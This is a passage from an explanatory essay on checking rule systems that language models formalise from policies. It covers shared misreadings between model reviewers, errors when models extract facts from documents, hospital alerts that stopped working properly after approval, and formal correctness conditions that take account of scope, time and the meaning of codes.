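The three translations are of the chatbot's answer, not the policy, so they can agree even if the rules contain a mistake. An example in the paper shows how much the verdict depends on those rules. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. Seniors get 40 per cent off, or 25 per cent if they pay partly with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value. Any discount carries a $10 fee, and a 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense". Without credits, the visit costs $35.75. With $15 of credits, the price after the discount and fee is $38.125, but the senior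 spends only $32.125, which tax brings to about $35.34. The senior can therefore just afford to go, and An and colleagues count two language models as wrong for saying otherwise.

But this calculation applies the tax to what the visitor spends. If "the final expense" means the price before credits, the tax is about $3.81 and the total is $35.94, which the senior can't afford. Three models could translate the chatbot's answer identically, and the solver could make no errors, even if no one had asked which meaning the park intended.

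Comparing formalisations of the policy itself would raise that question if the translators chose different meanings. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a different kind of translator, which reduces the risk that they all choose the same one. It derives the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built grammar of English and certifies a model's formula only if the formula is equivalent to one of them. If the sentence is ambiguous, though, the formula may match a reading that the sentence's author did not intend.

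### Reading the rules back

People who know a policy often can't read formal logic, so Amazon's service also displays the rules in English, using fixed templates such as "if … then …". An and colleagues avoid having a language model write this version because it might introduce errors. A fluent paraphrase could also hide a fault in a rule by stating what the policy ought to say, and the reviewer would approve the rule. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a report that also helps reviewers by linking each rule to statements in the source document and scoring how fully and accurately the rules represent it.

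In a case study, An and colleagues measured what human review added to the rules for an airline's refund policy. They ran 62 tests before and after the review:

| | Correct answers approved (of 44) | Wrong answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as the model wrote them | 11 | 2 |
| Rules after human review | 20 | 0 |

The review took several person-hours. The reviewers had access to about two-thirds of the tests while they worked, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

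One recurring fault involved exceptions that appeared far from the rule they modified. Under the policy's opening statement, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but exceptions are listed later. The model wrote the opening statement as an absolute rule and added another that grants a refund to anyone denied boarding. The two rules contradict each other for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, and the solver reported the case as impossible. If the model had not formalised the later passage, the rules would have been consistent and would have refused the refund, and the solver would not have detected the fault.

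The reviewers also found ambiguities in the policy. For example, it offers a refund for delays of at least five hours, but does not make clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway can claim it. Comparing the rules with the policy cannot settle this, so the airline has to decide.

Some researchers automate the reading back. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey that calls the checking of meaning "an open challenge", describes a method that translates a formula into prose and back into a formula, then uses a solver to compare the two formulas. This can detect a formula whose meaning changes in translation. But if a model writes "at most 1,000" for "below 1,000", an accurate back-translation will also say "at most 1,000", and the two formulas will match. Someone can find the error only by comparing the new prose with the original.

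### Separate reviewers and shared misreadings

Another language model can make that comparison. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a conventional program rejects Cedar policies that have invalid syntax, contradict each other or have no effect, and a language model judges whether the rest match the original instructions. According to the survey, such judges can consider the whole meaning of a text but offer no formal guarantee.

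*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections to a coding agent, such as "clean temporary files before finishing", into lasting rules with automatic checks. For each proposed check, a compiler generates examples in which the agent obeys the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning and labels the examples without seeing the expected labels. The system activates the check only if these labels match the expected ones and the check gives the expected result on every example. Otherwise, it can revise the check for up to three rounds. If no version passes, a clear rule remains as written guidance for the agent, while an ambiguous one stays inactive.

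In a preliminary test with six models, agents followed 54.0 per cent of users' preferences when they had the relevant rules in prose, and 70.1 per cent when the rules came with explicit criteria and checks. These figures show that checking helps agents comply, but they do not measure how many faulty checks the validation step catches.

Withholding the expected labels stops the reviewer from copying them, but the reviewer may still misread the rule in the same way as the first model call. Suppose the user also wants downloaded data removed, but both model calls treat the rule as covering only files with "temp" in their names. The labels will agree, the check will pass every example, and the agent will still leave the downloaded data behind.

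The value of a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each model misreads one clause in twenty and their errors are independent, both will misread about one clause in 400. If the second model makes all the same mistakes as the first, the rate stays at one in twenty and the second model adds nothing.

Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake. One of 20 insurance scenarios that Simpson and colleagues designed to be difficult concerned sound work that builders had damaged to reach a defective part. The policy covers such damage on large projects only if the claim first meets another condition, which this one did not. Three of the four model configurations, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, classified the damage as covered, and a majority vote would have given the same answer. Simpson wrote the expected answer, but the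 policy's own commentary describes the gap in cover, so these three were probably wrong.

The risk is greatest when a model writes both the rules and their tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a feature that generates test questions and answers from the same customer document that the rules come from. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced another, which works out how to change the rules so that they pass the customer's tests.

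Suppose the law requires the benefits office to count income after housing costs, but a model leaves out the deduction for housing costs in both the rules and the tests it writes. Every test passes despite the error. If a lawyer then corrects the rule, some tests will fail, and an automatic repair could restore the error. A customer can prevent this by writing the tests' expected answers, or checking them against the law, before running the repair.

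Amazon's service can also use a solver to generate scenarios from the rules, and a person who knows the policy can say what the outcome of each should be. The person's answer does not depend on the model's reading of the policy. But like the test cases that Knauf and colleagues derived from rules, these scenarios cannot cover anything the rules omit, such as housing costs.

Rules written by a language model can be checked against records of real decisions, which no model wrote. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) uses such records to assess rules that determine which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. It finds that earlier studies had mostly compared encoded law with the administration's own software, a calculator or the encodings themselves. Official records can also contain mistakes, but these are less likely to match a language model's misreading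 of the legal text.

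## Input facts, vocabulary and change over time

Rules that agree with the law and with records of past decisions can still produce a wrong decision if the system receives wrong facts. Suppose the benefits office's engine and rules are both faultless. An applicant has an income of 800 and savings of 20,000, but the database lists the savings as 5,000, so the office grants a benefit to which the applicant is not legally entitled.

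Neither condition has failed. The rules prescribe a grant for someone with savings of 5,000, the engine returns it, and a grant is the right answer for such a person. E(R, x), M(R, x) and D(x) are all equal, and the mistake is in x. The two conditions guarantee the right answer for the record x, but the office must give the applicant the right answer for their actual circumstances, w. The two answers are sure to agree only if x is accurate about everything that affects the decision.

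### False, missing and forged facts

An empty allergy field in a hospital record may mean that the patient has no known allergies or that nobody has recorded them. Under the closed-world assumption, a rule that permits penicillin unless the record lists an allergy to it treats both cases alike. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of 69 articles on software that warns physicians about patients' allergies, lists incomplete and inaccurate records among its main findings. It therefore recommends that hospitals record the absence of allergies explicitly.

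*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a study of when an AI system may rely on a message, uses a logic in which a set of facts and rules can support a claim, its negation, both or neither. The claim "not allergic" therefore needs its own evidence, and an empty allergy field supports neither "allergic" nor "not allergic".

Facts can also be false because somebody changed them on purpose. In the to-do list application described earlier, a Cedar policy lets users do anything to a list they own. Anyone who can edit the owner field can put their own name in it, and the engine will then correctly allow them to delete the list. The attacker has not changed the engine or the policies, so every proof about them still holds. Anyone who can edit an attribute can in effect change every decision that depends on it, so whoever reviews the policies needs to know who can edit the data.

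One defence is to accept facts only from authenticated sources. If the tax authority digitally signs an income figure, the benefits office can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the figure is true or up to date.

A second defence is to check types. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), collected 68 faults in hospital alerts. They mention rules that expect a number for a patient's potassium level and malfunction when the laboratory returns "specimen hemolyzed", meaning the sample was spoiled. A type check would reject that text. In another of their examples, a records system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds. A rule that expected pounds would treat a 70-kilogram adult as weighing about 32 kilograms. Since 70 is a valid number, a type check catches this error only if the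 type includes the unit.

A third defence is to refuse when data are missing. This suits access control, where a wrong refusal usually causes only a delay. It is less suitable for the benefits office, because an applicant without a payslip may still be entitled to the money. It is also less suitable for medical alerts, because an alert that doesn't fire for lack of data looks the same as one that doesn't fire because there is no problem. In those settings it is better to have a third answer, besides yes and no, that sends the case to a person.

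### When the facts use different words

A true fact can have no effect if its wording differs from the rule's. Tonguthaisri (2003), in *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning*, gives the example of a rule that shuts a motor down if "the motor is hot". If the input is "the motor is running hot", the rule does not fire and the motor stays on. The engine has looked for an exact match, as the rule semantics require, and the rule itself is sensible.

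Many systems use codes instead of free text, but then everybody has to use the same codes. The allergy review found no generally accepted terminology for allergies. A list of codes can also cover too much. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was including routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. In a similar case from the 2018 collection, an alert meant for patients who inhale the steroid fluticasone also fired for users of the nasal spray.

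Another approach is to translate each message into the rules' vocabulary before it reaches the engine. Alglave and Cousot's prototype looks messages up in a table and accepts a translation only if exactly one row matches. Otherwise the message has no defined meaning, and the system is not allowed to act on it. With such a table, "running hot" would at least fail visibly.

A translation can also create false conclusions by giving different facts the same name. Alglave and Cousot show this with an application for renewing passports, which has two rules about photographs:

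- If the application has observed a picture, the picture is a candidate.
- If the application has checked a picture, the picture is usable.

These rules do not make an unchecked picture usable. But suppose the screen shows both candidate and checked pictures as "picture present", and the rules use that status too. The first rule then leads from "observed" to "present" and the second from "present" to "usable", so every picture the application observes counts as usable.

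Alglave and Cousot call a merger of terms stable if it never adds conclusions of this kind, whatever the starting facts. The test for stability replaces each rule's conditions with other claims that now share their names. From these replacements, the original rules must still lead to the rule's conclusion or to a claim that shares its name. In the example, the merger fails when "candidate" replaces "checked", because the original rules never make a candidate usable. A rule with *a* conditions requires trying up to *k*^*a* replacements if each name covers at most *k* claims. With five conditions and three claims per name, that is at most 243.

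### Facts extracted by language models

A language model can easily interpret a phrase like "running hot", and many systems now use one to turn documents into facts for a rule engine. If the model misreads a document, the input facts x will contain errors.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports how often models extract such facts correctly. In the paper, Superficial Labs describes its own method for training models to follow explicit policies. An extractor turns a text into a structured list of claims, calculations and citations, and a program checks the list against the policies. In pilot studies, extraction accuracy rose from 72 per cent with GPT-3.5 in 2023 to 96 per cent with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Elsewhere, Ball gives error rates of 3.2 per cent for leading models and 1.4 per cent for several models working together.

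The texts in these tests were answers written by language models, many about arithmetic, code or cited documents. A bundle of payslips or a physician's notes may be harder to read. The LegalBench experiment in the previous section is newer and closer to real cases. Its system gave wrong answers in 5.2 per cent of cases, so faulty extraction caused wrong answers in at most 5.2 per cent. Models released since then probably make fewer mistakes.

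Small error rates add up when a decision depends on many facts. If each fact had a 3.2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a case with ten facts would contain at least one error 28 per cent of the time. At 1.4 per cent, it would do so 13 per cent of the time. Many of these errors would be harmless. For example, reading savings of 5,000 as 6,000 does not affect the benefit.

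Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when a model extracts facts from text. Ball found that five extractions from the same text agreed 99.6 per cent of the time when the model always chose its most likely output, but a model that misread a document in the same way each time would also produce matching extractions. Showing the extracted facts to someone who knows the case is more useful, because an applicant who cannot read formal rules can still see that the office has the wrong figure for their savings.

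### Hospital alerts that failed after approval

Even accurate facts can stop fitting the rules when something else changes. The best-documented examples come from clinical alerts, which are rules that remind physicians to order a test or warn them about a drug. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

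| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | The drug got a new code, which nobody added to the rule | 9,774 missed alerts in just over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 missed alerts in 850 days |
| All reminders | A software upgrade tidied the code that processes them | 859,182 extra alerts within days |
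| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | An outside service that classifies drugs broke down | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days |

The team estimated these effects by calculating how many alerts to expect, based on the counts from normal days and allowing for weekends and growth over time. An alert can fire several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was lower than the alert figures.

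Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can disturb the thyroid gland, so the hospital wants patients on it to have a thyroid test every year. The alert fired for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell only gradually. One of the investigators discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

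The lead-test rule had acquired conditions about the child's sex and smoking status, with no values filled in. The rule language did not define what such a condition meant, but the engine treated it as false, so the rule never fired. The official log showed no change to this rule since 2006, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

The two faults that produced extra alerts were much easier to notice. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms and cervical smears. In the aspirin case, the outside service reported that no drug belonged to the relevant class, so the alert fired for patients who were already taking aspirin. Stopping when data were missing would not have helped, because the service returned a definite "no" instead of an error.

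Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Eighteen named software upgrades as a contributing factor, and the same number named changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and nine had found them through ongoing tests. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The officers answered a request on a professional mailing list, and those with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to reply, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is nationally.

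The 2018 collection covers 14 sites across the United States and sorts its 68 cases by cause. Under the definitions used here, the causes fall into these groups:

| Where the fault lies | Causes, with number of cases | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Defects in the medical records software (10) | 10 |
| Rules | Mistakes in building a rule (14) or designing it (11), text that does not match the rule's logic (3), rules switched on or off by mistake (2), a change to a part that another rule shared (1) | 31 |
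| Neither | New codes or terms (10), new values or units (6), failures of outside services (4) | 20 |
| Depends on the case | Moving rules from one computer system to another (7) | 7 |

The last row is mixed because a transfer sometimes corrupted a rule's logic, which is an engine fault, and sometimes put an untested rule into use by mistake.

The row marked "neither" is open to dispute. A rule that looks for code 40 was right when the hospital approved it and became wrong when the code changed. If the rules condition has to hold every day, not just on the day of approval, the ten cases of new codes belong with the rules, which would then account for 41 cases. Either way, approving a rule once is not enough, because in 31 of the 68 cases the rule had worked correctly at first.

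These numbers cover only the malfunctions that people reported. The collection contains 33 alerts that fired when they should not have and 18 that failed to fire, but Wright and colleagues note that users are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists changes in clinical recommendations, working practices, software releases and hospital policy as causes of malfunctioning alerts. Unlike a new drug code, a new recommendation changes D itself, so an alert that was right last year can now give outdated advice. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) states that such rules need continuous maintenance. It also reports that clinicians in large South Korean hospitals overrode 73 per cent of alerts from the national drug-review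 system, largely because of alert fatigue. Clinicians who dismiss most alerts may not notice when one is wrong.

### The environment as a third ingredient

The standard way to account for a system's environment in formal verification is to model it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. The verifier determines whether the system has the property in that environment.

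The two-part standard covers the system (the engine and the rules) and the property (agreement with the right answer), but it does not treat the environment separately. For the amiodarone alert, a model of the environment would have included the assumption that every prescription for the drug appears under code 40. Given that assumption, the hospital could have proved that the alert fires for every patient who is due a test. A proof from 2008 would still have been valid in 2010, but by then the assumption was false.

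Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that verification theorems about an AI agent generally show that its behaviour meets certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. A verified system can therefore still do harm if an assumption is false or the requirements are wrong. Wrong requirements include rules that were wrong from the start. The two-part standard leaves out the other problem, false assumptions about the environment.

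If the system were declared to be only for cases with accurate records, the office could not tell which applicants were in scope, because a record with a false savings figure of 5,000 looks exactly like one with a true figure. The standard does mention scope, and such a declaration could be an attempt to account for the environment there. None of the examples in this section would then count against the conditions.

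According to Seshia and colleagues, engineers usually model a system's environment as allowing more behaviour than can really occur, so that a proof covers everything that might happen. This works for a device driver, whose connections to the rest of the computer are well defined. For a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a very permissive model produces too many false bug reports to be useful. A benefits system with a fixed set of fields is closer to the device driver, but even there the model cannot be completely permissive, because no rule about amiodarone can be correct if any code might stand for any drug.

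### Smith's argument and a reply

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in a 1985 essay, *The Limits of Correctness*, that this difficulty affects every proof about a program. Programmers work from a model that leaves out most of the world. For Smith, proving a program "correct" shows only that it is consistent with its specification, and both are formal descriptions that depend on the model. The computer acts in the world itself, and the proof does not show how well the model fits that world.

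Smith gives the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960. Its radar had picked up a reflection from the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a proof that the system met their specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

Smith is right about proofs, but the rules condition doesn't depend on what anyone has proved. It compares the rules with D, the right answer in the domain, rather than with a second formal description. People therefore have to use evidence other than proof, such as laboratory results or court decisions, to establish that the rules fit the world. A proof narrows that work. Once the hospital has proved that its alert is right as long as code 40 covers every prescription, it knows to watch for prescriptions that code 40 doesn't cover. This reply to Smith is weaker for input facts,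 because D(x) is the right answer for the record as given, and the standard doesn't require x to be true.

Seshia and colleagues suggest monitoring such assumptions automatically. Designers look for assumptions that guarantee the property and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally they would find the weakest such assumptions, but they may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to check. For the amiodarone alert, a program could compare the hospital's drug dictionary with the codes in the rules every night and report any amiodarone code that the rules lack. Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

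Such a program can check only the assumptions that somebody has written down, and nobody had written one down about the moon. Monitoring the system's output can reveal some of the unwritten ones. In one of the 2018 cases, a hospital lost its connection to an outside service that assesses orders for scans. No alerts appeared for four days and nobody complained, but an automatic monitor detected that a rule that usually fired more than 1,000 times a day had stopped firing. The same monitor might well have missed the amiodarone fault, which reduced alerts slowly over several years.

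### Correctness with a scope, a date and a code book

Alglave and Cousot write some of these assumptions into the definition of correctness. Their condition applies to any component that reasons with symbols, such as a rule engine or an SMT solver. Let H be the encoded facts that the component receives, c a conclusion that it returns, and sem the map from encoded statements to their meanings. The component is correct within the system's scope at time t if, for every such H and c:

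sem(c) follows from the facts sem(h), for all h in H, under the rules for that scope at time t.

The engine condition requires E(R, x) to equal M(R, x), and does not involve dates or the meaning of codes. In the new condition, the scope determines which rules count, so an application for renewing British passports can leave out the rules for first passports. The time matters because a conclusion that followed last year may not follow under this year's rules. The map sem gives the meaning of stored values. If sem maps a stored weight of 70 to 70 kilograms but the component treats it as pounds, its conclusions about the dose will not follow from the real weight, and it fails the condition.

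The new condition is weaker in one respect, because it requires the component to be sound but not necessarily complete. The missing amiodarone alert would not have violated it, since an alert that never appears is not a false conclusion. The condition also refers to the rules after any merging of terms, so in the photograph example a component that declares an unchecked picture usable counts as correct. Correctness carries over to the original rules only if the merger is stable.

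Acting on a conclusion requires further checks. In the passport example, an AI agent checks a draft application for a user called Oma and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the new one. Before each action, the system therefore checks that its log contains evidence that has not been invalidated by a later event, that the user has authorised the action, and that the change it would make is permitted. If any check remains unsettled, the system does not act.

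The log contains only events that somebody or something recorded. If the government changes its requirements for photographs and the application never reads the new guidance, no entry in the log will invalidate the old check.

Alglave and Cousot also prove that if a safe system's observations cannot distinguish two situations, and an action is acceptable in only one of them, the system must refuse the action in both. A benefits office that could not detect foreign savings, and wanted never to pay anyone wrongly, would have to refuse every applicant who might have some. To pay the honest applicants, it would need another source of information, such as bank records. Deciding whether a given number of sources is enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

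The application's developers supply the list of possible situations as an input to the proof, along with the domain knowledge and the meanings of the messages, and the framework does not verify any of them. So far, Alglave and Cousot have worked through only a small passport example in full. If the designers of the Greenland station had used the same method but left the moon off their list, they could have proved their system safe, and it could still have reported an attack at moonrise.
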